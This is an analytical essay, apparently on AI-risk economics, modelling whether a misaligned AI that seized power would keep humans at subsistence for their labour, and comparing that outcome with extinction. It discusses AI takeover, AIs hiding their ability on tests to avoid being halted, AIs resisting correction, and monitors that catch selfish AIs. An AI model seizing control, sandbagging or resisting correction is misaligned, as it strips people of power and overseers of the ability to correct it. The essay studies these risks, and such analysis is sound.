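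In normal times, the selfish type reproduces faster. But AIs that share software or infrastructure can fail together, and people then help to restore them. If people prefer to restore the AIs that served them, being helpful works as insurance, and natural selection favours some helpfulness.

That amount may be too small for people. In the model, the human growth rate in each generation is

γ + Λ × [f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋].

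Here γ is human growth without AI (Mohseni uses γ for the cost of conflict), f is the share of AI activity that helps people, β₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm from selfish activity. Λ rises with the ratio of AIs to people. Once there are very many AIs, the human population keeps growing only if f is above a threshold. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations the threshold is 0.32, but selection produces an f of only 0.20.

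If the AIs can't restore themselves, they depend entirely on the people they are harming. As the human population declines, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AIs. The AI population collapses, the human population recovers, and then the number of AIs grows again. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population never tends to zero under these assumptions. Dependence can therefore prevent extinction without helping people enough to sustain human growth.

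The protection is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't rule out severe population crashes. In the equations, a population can recover from any size above zero, but a real one might not recover from a few thousand scattered survivors.

Once the AIs can restore themselves and grow without people, this protection disappears. In another simulation, people direct their help almost perfectly. With its settings, the formulas imply that selection favours enough help only if people's capacity for repair is at least nearly six times the AIs' own. Between about two and six times, the AIs help people a little, but not enough. People in the simulation start below the safe level, and whether they reach it depends partly on luck, because frequent early failures slow the AIs down and give people time to grow in number. People reached the safe level within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

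Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions and say that the real values are hard to estimate. Their AIs also don't plan, whereas a single patient AI could foresee the collapse and, like a stationary bandit, keep enough people alive to do the repairs. It could also foresee how useful it would be to do the repairs itself.

### When subsistence would last

Keeping humanity at subsistence level requires an AI that is strong enough to dictate terms to everyone but unable to replace human workers with machines that use fewer resources. This combination is unusual but possible, because an AI might gain power through software, persuasion or control of weapons, while replacing workers takes mines, factories and time. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

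Humanity may also never be kept at subsistence level. An AI that expected to become self-sufficient soon might wait until then to seize power, so that it wouldn't depend on workers who could sabotage it. If it still gave human welfare no weight, people would go directly from their present lives to whatever it left them once it didn't need them. In the better cases, people would keep enough bargaining power, or enough ability to live without the AI, to refuse to work for bare subsistence.

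If an AI did take control before it could replace people, subsistence would probably last only until the AI no longer needed human labour. That could take a few years if Cotra is right about robots, or several decades if Lee is.

The patience that makes Thompson's AI prefer taxing to stealing would also give it a reason to end its need for human labour. Suppose keeping people at work uses 2% of the AI's resources in every period, as in the worked case, and a one-off investment would let it produce the same amount without them. If it values the next period at 90% of the present one, it would spend up to 18% of one period's output on that investment. If it values the next period at 99%, it would spend almost two full periods' output. An impatient AI might keep people indefinitely because replacing them would take too many resources up front.

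Subsistence would last under a patient AI only if the AI always needed some work that people always did more cheaply, counting their food, housing and supervision, than any machine it could build. That could happen if AI never becomes self-sufficient, which Lee gives a 10% or 20% chance, and a permanent need for human judgement might have the same effect. Even then, the AI would keep only as many people as that work required.

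## Look for anything that would improve the terms

While an AI still needs human work, people may be able to get more from it than the minimum they need to keep working. They might move to a rival AI, refuse to produce, or persuade the AI to make promises it cannot break. The AI might also care about them a little.

### Somewhere else to go

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), the latest version of the paper with the taxing AI, also covers the case of several equally strong AIs. Each can rob the people in its own area but not the other AIs, and people can move some of their production to a neighbouring AI's area. If the local AI steals everything, they leave and never come back. It can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that they stay.

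As with taxation, the AI limits how much it steals only if it is patient enough, but here its reason is that theft brings in little once the producers have left. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

People stay if they lose less to skimming than they would by moving to the neighbour. If the neighbour takes 40 sacks in every 100, the local AI can take 39, or more if moving is hard. Thompson assumes that the neighbour takes less than everything, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is kinder. So the model explains how one lenient AI can restrain another, but not why any AI would be lenient.

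In Mohseni's version, the AIs bid for people, and this competition raises people's share. People can work with only one AI. The winner gives them a share x and keeps 1 − x, while an AI that loses the bidding produces only θ, the fraction it can produce without people. Each AI therefore raises its bid until 1 − x equals θ, and people get 1 − θ. The table applies this to the earlier worked case, in which people needed a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before AI, and a single AI with complete bargaining power gave them 0.02.

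| AI's independence θ | Share from a single AI | Share when AIs compete | People's payoff when AIs compete (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Competition for human labour gives people the full value of their work, so it helps them more when the AI depends on them more. If the AI would lose half its output without people, competition raises their share 25-fold, from 2% of output to 50%. If it would lose only 2%, competition adds nothing, because people already receive that much at subsistence.

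The AIs also have to really compete with each other. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as one party, and Thompson accepts that rivals might collude. They could agree to return runaways, or close their borders as the gangs of San Salvador did.

Rivalry can also make things worse, because an AI that expects to lose its territory to a neighbour has a short time horizon, like a roving bandit. People gain from rivalry between AIs if people can move easily between territories and the AIs' hold on those territories is secure.

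### Refusing to produce

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people and no stake in what they produce later. People move first, and the AI steals any large stock of zinc they make. If they make only enough for themselves, the AI has little to steal, but it can pay them in advance to make more.

Suppose the zinc is worth E to the AI after it has paid, and leaving people alone and looking elsewhere is worth I. Delivery comes later, so the AI discounts E by a factor β. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I. If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, and they live on what they make for themselves.

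Thompson took this model from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which studies trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century using the reports of about twenty European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns, and most villages had no defences, so a caravan could often take whatever it found. The villagers could not outrun it or punish it afterwards.

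They could, however, leave the rubber in the forest. Traders had to pay first, usually in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, which the villagers used up before anyone could take it back, and then wait months or even years for delivery. One trader, Henrique Dias de Carvalho, wrote that giving credit was indispensable to trading there successfully. Credit also gave a trader a reason to keep his debtors alive and protect them from other caravans, since dead villagers could not repay him. By the end of the century, Angola was exporting nearly $4 million worth of goods a year from the remote interior.

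So weak people have traded with stronger people who could have robbed them. But Leeson also found that credit did little to stop caravans that wanted slaves, because a village's people, unlike goods it had not yet harvested, were already there to be seized. Travellers rarely mentioned this kind of credit in the first half of the nineteenth century. It became common as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves, after Angola's slave trade was abolished in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. An AI that wants human labour is more like the caravans that wanted slaves. People could still withhold care or skill from it, but only in work that it could not force them to do.

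The villagers could also hold out because they fed themselves. In Thompson's model, people who refuse to produce a surplus still have enough to live on. But an AI that controlled the land or handed out the food could wait until they were hungry.

Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers just slightly more than they would have had without trade, which means close to subsistence. It is unclear how often this happened. Some villages did well. The British traveller Verney Lovett Cameron complained that villagers with plenty of cloth would sell him nothing or asked more than he could afford, but these villagers had constant dealings with the coast.

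Thompson's model avoids this problem by fixing the price. In the credit model, where the AI pays in advance, people get their highest possible payoff. This equals their payoff from ordinary trade and exceeds their payoff in the tax model, where an AI with a long-term stake taxes them. People do better under credit because they can choose how much to produce, whereas the tax model gives them no choices. Yet Thompson describes the credit case as worse for people than the tax case. If the single dominant AI could also set the price, advance payment would bring people back to about where they started.

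A refusal works only if others don't take the job. Mohseni's Proposition 8 describes an AI that can get something it needs from any of several identical groups of people. Suppose a mine is worth 100 to the AI, two towns could each run it, and a town without the job has to live on 13. If one town asks for 60, the other can ask for 59, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 13, however badly the AI needs the mine. If the towns bargained together, they could ask for most of the 100.

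A general strike would be hard to organise for the reason Olson gave about revolts, and the AI could make it harder by rewarding the first people to go back to work. If Cotra's estimate of the workforce is right, each striker would also have many possible replacements, although most would need training.

A few thousand people who run something irreplaceable could organise much more easily. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI cares nothing for this group, it stays above the pre-AI baseline until θ reaches 0.92. The rest of the population falls below the baseline much earlier. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and lose more in a conflict, but the example of the two towns shows why their bargaining power might be low. The small group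 could use its position to get better terms for everyone, or only for itself.

### Promises that hold

An AI that capped its share to win people's trust, as Thompson suggests, would gain only if the extra output were worth more to it than the freedom it gave up.

Suppose people grow 200 sacks of grain if they are sure the AI will take no more than half, but only 100 if they expect it to take 80 of them. Capping its share at half raises the AI's income from 80 sacks to 100, and people keep 100 instead of 20. But once the 200 sacks are in the barn, the AI could seize 180 of them, so people will plant the larger crop only if they believe it has made itself unable to do this. Even if the promise were perfectly reliable, the AI would choose the cap that brought it the most grain, and people's terms would improve no further than that.

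Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to make promises between people and AIs reliable. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. No court would survive to enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, but courts could enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end this trade.

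In Salib and Goldstein's model, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges trade has earned more than an attack would. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if the discounting is steep enough, an attack is worth more however long trade continues. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that valued next year's income at 90% of this year's would need at least 176 exchanges a year for trade to be worth more than an attack. An economy with billions of contracts would easily have enough exchanges at these payoffs, but the payoffs are invented.

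Trade doesn't make peace certain even when it is worth more than war, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a sacrifice that signals they mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. For example, religious conflict is lower today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading.

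This is evidence about whether groups fight, and much less about how they divide what they produce. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so each prefers any peace that gives it more. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, the AI could expect about 94% from fighting and people about 1%. Both sides would then prefer any peace that gave people between about 1% and 6%, so a lasting peace could leave people very poor.

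Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about the terms, partly because an AI could offer knowledge in exchange for labour, which would take little from the AI and may benefit people greatly. Mohseni's formula partly supports this view. If technology made resources 50 times as productive in human hands, instead of 10 times, the minimal share of 2% would restore the pre-AI baseline. But this assumes that keeping people at work still takes 2% of the resources. The same technology would probably reduce the resources needed to maintain workers, and an AI with complete bargaining power would keep the difference.

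They also accept that rights give no protection against an AI that can win a war with trivial losses and gains nothing from trade. To keep AIs from reaching that point, the law could forbid them to improve at the tasks people still do best. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, since AIs need those chips more than people do. In Mohseni's worked case, people facing a fully independent AI would have to be able and willing to make it lose more than a tenth of its full output to stay above the baseline. In Thompson's simplest model, the AI behaves well only if people lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it.

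Mohseni recommends securing binding promises about what people will get once the AI is stronger while they can still refuse to let it develop further, because later promises would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Suppose people have a payoff of 0.80 today and can still halt the AI's development, but would get only 0.13 once it no longer needed them. They should halt it, even if both sides could gain from continuing. A binding promise of at least 0.80 would solve this problem, but it would have to bind an AI that might one day outwit whoever enforced it.

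They may not know how long that will be. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on their tests. In Mohseni's model, this is true even of an AI that shares people's goals, as long as hiding its ability has little downside and the tests often fail to detect that it is doing so.

### An AI that cares a little

So far we have assumed that the AI gives human welfare no weight. In a vast economy, even slight concern might be enough to lift people above subsistence, because supporting them would take so little of the AI's resources. If an AI had a thousand times as many resources as the world uses now, it could give everyone twice what they use today with 0.2% of them.

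Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that legal freedoms would give unaligned AIs less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. Mohseni also takes from the post the argument that satisfying people who care only about what they consume takes few resources, so an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them.

In the tax model's growth argument, the ruler let people share in growth because he wanted more work from them. An AI that needs no human work loses a little of its own output with everything it leaves to people. Growth makes that loss small, but the AI still has to care about people to accept it. Mohseni calculates how much it has to care.

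Let α be the weight the AI puts on people's payoff u(x), with the remaining 1 − α on its own output. Let κ be its capability, meaning the output it gets from one unit of resources. An AI that no longer needs people wants to maximise

(1 − α)·κ(1 − x) + α·u(x).

Giving people slightly more costs it (1 − α)κ and brings it α·u′(x), where u′(x) is what the extra resources add to people's payoff. With complete bargaining power, it goes on giving as long as the gain is larger than the cost. People end up above the pre-AI baseline if that is still true at x_h, the share that restores the baseline:

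α·u′(x_h) > (1 − α)κ, so α > κ/(κ + u′(x_h)).

In the worked case, s is 10, x_h is 0.1 and u′(x_h) is 10/e, or about 3.68. If κ is 100, the threshold is 100/103.68, or about 0.96, so the AI would have to put about 96% of the weight on people and 4% on its own goal. Less bargaining power would hardly change this. Mohseni also derives a minimum that applies however the resources are divided, and here it is 0.94.

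Slight concern for people doesn't help them in this example. The first small amount of resources raises their payoff at a rate of 10 per unit, so the AI gives them nothing out of concern if the weight on that concern is below about 0.91. This result depends on the shape of u. If avoiding starvation added far more to u than later comforts did, an AI with slight concern might keep people alive, but it still wouldn't restore their old standard of living.

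The threshold of 0.96 also depends on the units. If we measured the AI's output in units a hundred times larger, κ would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.21, although the AI would behave in exactly the same way. A threshold of 0.96 means that one unit of human payoff has to matter to the AI about 27 times as much as one unit of its own output, not that the AI has to be 96% good in any everyday sense.

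Mohseni's more general claim is that the threshold approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable. This claim doesn't depend on the units, but it assumes that the AI has a goal it can always pursue further with more resources, and that those resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people.

| AI's capability κ | Threshold if s stays at 10 | Threshold if s rises in step with κ |
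|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

The last column supports the argument that keeping people would take few resources. If the AI's technology makes resources more useful to people as fast as it makes them more useful to the AI, the required concern stops rising. Mohseni doubts that this would continue, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. Farming alone now takes up roughly a third of the world's land, so keeping people may also take a lot of resources in the early decades, when an ambitious AI would most want to build.

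A limited goal would improve the terms much more. Suppose an AI wants to make a fixed number of paperclips and needs only nine tenths of the resources to do it. The last tenth is worth nothing to it, so the threshold falls to zero and any concern for people would lead it to leave that tenth to them. Even an AI with no such concern might leave people alone if it could reach its goal without using anything they had. Mohseni accepts both points. Barnett's argument therefore works best for AIs with limited goals, and whether people will build such AIs is a question about alignment.

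People may also want more than consumption, such as the ability to correct the AI. Mohseni finds that even an AI with a limited goal will allow correction only if it has some concern for people, because a correction could stop it from reaching its goal, and that the more effective correction is, the more concern the AI needs. Without that concern, people could live comfortably but remain permanently powerless.

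The AI also has to care about people's welfare itself rather than something easier to measure. Suppose an AI puts a weight of 0.97 on a measure of human welfare, but the measure rises by only half a unit when real welfare rises by one. In Mohseni's model, the AI bargains as if its weight on welfare were 0.94, below the threshold of 0.96.

An AI's concern for people is harder to sustain when it has rivals. An AI that leaves a tenth of its resources to people grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, so selfish AIs spread unless others punish them. If a selfish AI loses half its resources when monitors catch it, they have to catch it at least a fifth of the time to cancel its advantage. If AIs do the monitoring themselves, detection gets worse as more of them turn selfish, and beyond a certain point the selfish ones take over.

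### Which improvements come from need

Mohseni separates good outcomes that rest on exchange from those that rest on care by asking whether people would still be better off than before if the AI did not care about them at all. Bids from rival AIs, a strike by people the AI cannot replace, and a cap that the AI adopts to raise output can all pass this test. Each helps people get better terms for something the AI wants, and a defender of the stationary-bandit argument can fairly appeal to them, but they disappear when the AI stops needing people.

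Concern for people fails the test by definition, because Olson's bandit acts out of self-interest. Such concern may still be the better hope. Someone who expects an AI to provide for people because satisfying them takes few resources is predicting that the AI will have fairly good values. Its patience and its stake in their output don't make that prediction more likely to be true.

Laws can belong to either group. While people can still punish an AI for breaking a law, it obeys out of self-interest. Once they can't, Mohseni argues, either another AI has to enforce the law, in which case the enforcer's concern for people matters, or the constraint has to be built into the first AI, which is a form of alignment. Thompson suggests that people could also pay a self-sufficient AI to reduce the harm it does them, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. But such an AI wants nothing that people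 own, so it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

People might be able to use an AI's need for their labour to gain protection that outlasts that need. While the AI still depended on them, they could refuse to work unless it let them inspect its goals, change them or build in limits that it could not remove. The AI would agree because it needed their work, but any protection that remained once it no longer did would come from its altered goals. Mohseni regards the period of dependence mainly as time to do this.

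## Compare the outcome with extinction and with a good future

The counterargument ends with a value judgement. Critics say that even if an AI kept some people alive and working, this would be no reason for optimism, because those people would live badly. An optimist can reply that living badly is better than being dead. Both may be right, because the forecast could be good news in some ways but not in others.

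"Preservation" could mean that humanity avoids extinction, that the survivors have lives worth living, or that humanity keeps its prospects and can still reach a good future. If the AI really needs human labour, there is reason to expect humanity to survive for as long as that need lasts. The other two claims need separate arguments, and the second doesn't establish the third, since a prisoner serving a life sentence may be glad to be alive and still have no prospects.

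### A catastrophe that leaves people alive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls a harm terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly and greatly reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include death and a life sentence for a single person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is a terminal harm to all of humankind, so permanently enslaving humanity would fit the definition even if nobody died.

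*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia. In the third, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Permanent subsistence under an AI would be a dystopia of this kind, since the mines, power stations and chip factories would keep running.

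Both definitions require the loss to be permanent. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. By that standard, an AI that ruled for forty years and then lost control would not have caused an existential catastrophe. If it instead let everyone die after forty years, the catastrophe would be extinction.

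*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct now, painlessly. If permanent subsistence were worth 5% of the future humanity would otherwise have had, it would destroy 95% of that value. Greaves's examples include a war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population in subsistence conditions for good, and a permanent world dictatorship under which most people have very low welfare. An AI that needed only a few workers and paid them as little as possible would combine these two outcomes.

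The AI's own life might also count, since Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, and an AI built here could qualify. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans as the dominant beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings were intelligent and sentient and lived well. Someone who expects an AI ruler to have a rich and happy existence could therefore accept everything critics say about the human workers and still think the future was going well. But Thompson's paperclip maker may feel nothing, and the stationary-bandit argument gives no reason to think it feels anything.

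*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the term because "existential" suggests a threat to existence. It argues that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, but that whether to prioritize preventing other losses of potential is a separate question. The objection is reasonable. Calling permanent subsistence an existential catastrophe means that humanity would lose most of what it could have had, but people living through it might still prefer it to death.

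### Whether poor people are happy

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument that they might. He expects that people will one day copy human minds into computers, and that the copies will multiply until each earns barely enough to keep running. According to *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*, he thinks these many lives near subsistence will be happy. One of his blog posts is titled "Poor Folks Do Smile".

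History gives the argument some force. DeLong (2017) writes in *Rethinking Productivity Growth* that almost all human populations lived near subsistence between 7000 BC and AD 1500, on less than $1.50 a day in today's terms. If nobody can have a worthwhile life at that level, nearly every life in those 8,500 years was a misfortune for the person who lived it. Few people believe this about their own ancestors. *No, human life was not a misery until the 1950s* argues that feelings of joy and contentment have value in themselves, whatever else is going on, and that people who say they don't want to live often act as if they do. Its example is the author's uncle, who repeatedly said he didn't want to live but carefully avoided Covid. Fear of death could also explain his caution, which is therefore weak evidence that his life was good.

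Surveys give mixed results on how happy very poor people are. In Brookings' *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2016), Carol Graham describes a paradox of happy peasants and frustrated achievers. Poor people are on average less happy than rich people, but very poor people often report being very happy. One survey of hunter-gatherers found an average happiness of 5.83 on a seven-point scale. *Hunter-gatherer happiness* suggests that this high score may partly reflect how people understood the survey and what answers they thought were expected. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) concludes from survey data that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view of it.

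Another kind of survey tests whether people would give up years of life to avoid poverty. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) questioned about 20,000 people in seven countries, from Nigeria to the United States. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would leave them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives.

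Suppose someone has D years left without the drug and D + N years with it. Let θ be the fraction of a year's value that a person loses by being poor (Mohseni used the same letter for the AI's independence). Without the drug, the remaining years are worth D. With it, they are worth (1 − θ)(D + N). Ignoring any discount for later years, the person should take the drug if

θ < N/(D + N).

Decerf and colleagues could vary D and N to find out how many people had a θ below each threshold. Their central estimate of θ is 0.75, so a year in poverty keeps about a quarter of its value, and losing one year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years poor. A person with that θ and ten years left would accept lifelong poverty only in exchange for more than thirty extra years of life. But if the alternative were immediate death, D would be zero and the person would accept any number of years in poverty.

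This supports both sides, because people think poverty takes away most of what makes a year worth having but would still choose it over dying. The preference for poverty over death is partly built into the result, though, because Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of lost life. Their poverty lines also range from $950 a year in Nigeria to $16,800 in the United States, so most respondents were imagining something more comfortable than subsistence.

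All these people were poor, or imagined being poor, in ordinary societies. Kiryas Joel is a village of about 21,000 Hasidic Jews in New York State, and about 70% of them lived in households below the federal poverty line when the post about it appeared. Most of the men devoted themselves to religious study, and families were large. One reader objected that studying the village to understand life at subsistence was like studying the poorest member of a billionaires' country club to learn how beggars live. The residents had chosen their way of life, and the village received food stamps and Medicaid.

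A medieval peasant had a family, feast days and a slack season after the harvest, and these may explain much of whatever happiness he had. An AI that maximised work per unit of food would allow them only if they led to enough extra work to make up for the food and time they used. Hanson may well be right that low consumption is compatible with a good life. A critic would also need to show that the AI would take away what makes a poor life good, and the history of slavery suggests that it often would.

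### Staying alive in case things change

Survival also has option value, the value of keeping a choice open, because captives might one day become free, while extinction is final. Greaves points out that people who had just witnessed a global takeover could not be certain that it was permanent.

Suppose that in each year of the AI's rule there is a chance a that something frees people, and a chance b that the AI stops needing them and lets them die. The probability that freedom comes first is

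a/(a + b).

An AI that needed people for fifty years on average would have a b of 2%. If a is 0.1% and freedom leads straight to a good future, the formula makes captivity worth 0.1/2.1, or about 4.8%, of that future, even if the years of captivity themselves are worth nothing. If a is only 0.01%, captivity is worth about 0.5%.

People kept at subsistence level by an AI might eventually be freed, which is a real advantage over extinction. A British Act of Parliament and a Union army did most to end slavery in the two largest English-speaking slave societies, and both came from outside the plantations. Under a single dominant AI, there would be no such outsiders. People might still become free if the AI broke down, lost a war with a rival, or came to care about them. While it still needed their labour, they might also make it accept changes to its goals. The AI would presumably try to prevent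 most of these things and get better at preventing them as it grew stronger, so the chance of freedom is likely to fall over time.

Conditions could also get worse. An AI that learned more about human bodies might find harsher ways to get work out of them. Extinction would rule out those futures too.

### The objection to a kind master

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying that once computers got control, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". A pet is usually better off than a farm animal, because its owner wants it to be happy. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that people would not be free even if the AI treated them well, whether because it wanted them to be happy or because generous treatment raised their output.

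Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading modern theorist, set out the reason in *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests as the other understands them. A master who never gives an order still dominates his slave, because he could give one whenever he liked.

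Even if the master is kind, people in this position have reason to flatter him and guess at his moods, and they can't plan far ahead, because whatever they have lasts only as long as he wishes. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, which nobody could do with an AI that controlled the food supply.

By Pettit's standard, even a benevolent AI that interfered only for people's good would dominate them. Pettit thinks that even a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can effectively contest its decisions. Their final resort is to overthrow the government, which they could not do to a vastly more capable AI. Even an AI that had never wanted to harm people could harm them if it came to want to. To remove the domination, its makers would have to build it so that it could never form such a wish, and nobody knows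 how to do that. Doing so would also lock in any mistake, however slight, in its idea of human interests.

Many people reject this account of freedom. On the more familiar view, someone is free if nobody actually stops him from doing what he wants, so a well-treated person whom the AI left alone would be free enough. Even someone who accepts Pettit's account might trade some freedom for a long and comfortable life.

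The objection also applies to almost any future in which one AI holds overwhelming power, including the comfortable ones. It therefore widens the gap between a future under a master and one in which people govern themselves, but it gives no reason to prefer extinction, since the dead aren't free either. It also makes some of the better terms people might obtain preferable to others. If the AI caps its tax because the cap raises output, its power remains arbitrary, because it can remove the cap when that suits it. A cap that people could enforce against the AI would give them some freedom as well as more grain.

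### When captivity would be worse than extinction

Captivity would be worse than extinction if the lives in it contained more bad than good and there was too little chance of anything better. Whether it meets that standard depends partly on one's ethical views. Greaves notes that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction is bad. On such a view, the agony of a few workers could outweigh the tolerable lives of many others.

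Unlike extinction, subsistence can be better or worse depending on how many people are kept alive. In the feeding model, more valuable work led the ruler to keep a hundred times as many people on the same rations. That would make the outcome a hundred times as good if each life were slightly good, or a hundred times as bad if each were slightly worse than nothing.

An AI that values people only for their work would not create the worst imaginable worlds, in which a ruler wants his victims to suffer. It gains nothing from suffering that yields no work, and causing it takes effort. But it also has no reason to prevent suffering unless doing so gets it more work. Suppose a worker has a rotten tooth that keeps him awake, and the AI pulls it so that he will work better. If he would be back at work just as soon without an anaesthetic, the AI won't use one. It would also leave untreated any grief,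 loneliness or chronic pain that doesn't slow people down, even though relieving some of it might take almost no effort.

The AI's need for labour also gives it a motive to treat people in ways that hurt them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them. A very advanced AI with no use for people would not put them through such processes. If it cared about people even slightly, the essay argues, it could let them live well on a small share of its resources, though they would never regain control. If it didn't care, they would probably die. Being useful might therefore keep people alive under an indifferent AI, but it might also expose them to harm for as long as they stayed useful.

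### Moving twenty points of probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of permanent subsistence and a 40% chance of a good future. Then she reads Thompson, decides that a patient AI would probably keep people to work for it, and moves 20 percentage points from extinction to subsistence. Her chance of a good future is still 40%, so her outlook has improved only if permanent subsistence is better than extinction.

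Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good future has a value of 100, and subsistence has a value of V. The expected value of the future is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from extinction to subsistence therefore changes the expected value by 0.2 × (V − 0), or a fifth of V.

| Value of subsistence | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
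|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.5 | 41.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| −10 | 39 | 37 | −2 |

In the top row, her estimate of the chance of extinction has fallen by 20 points, or two fifths, and the expected value has risen by 1. Moving a single point from extinction to a good future would have raised the expected value by the same amount, and moving all 20 would have raised it by 20.

The value of 5 is invented, but it would follow if a fifth as many people lived at subsistence as in a good future and each of their lives was worth a quarter as much. This calculation adds up welfare across everyone who ever lives, which is controversial. Someone who cares only about people alive today might use just the quarter and give subsistence a value of 25. But an AI that needed only 6% of those people would let the rest die, which lowers the average to 1.5. Moving 20 points would then add only 0.3.

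The calculation also assumes that the chance of a good future stays at 40%. If people came to believe that a misaligned AI would have to look after them, they might put less effort into aligning it. Suppose this lowered the chance of a good future to 38% and raised the chance of subsistence to 32%, with extinction at 30%. With subsistence valued at 5, the expected value would be 39.6, which is lower than the 40.5 she started with, even though her estimate of extinction had fallen by 20 points. At these values, a fall of little more than one point in the chance of a good future is enough to cancel the benefit.

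For the same reason, two people's estimates of extinction don't show which of them is more hopeful. One person may give extinction a probability of 10%, subsistence 60% and a good future 30%. Another may give extinction 40% and a good future 60%, and ignore subsistence. The first person thinks extinction is only a quarter as likely. But if extinction is worth 0, subsistence 5 and a good future 100, the first person's expected value is 33 and the second's is 60.
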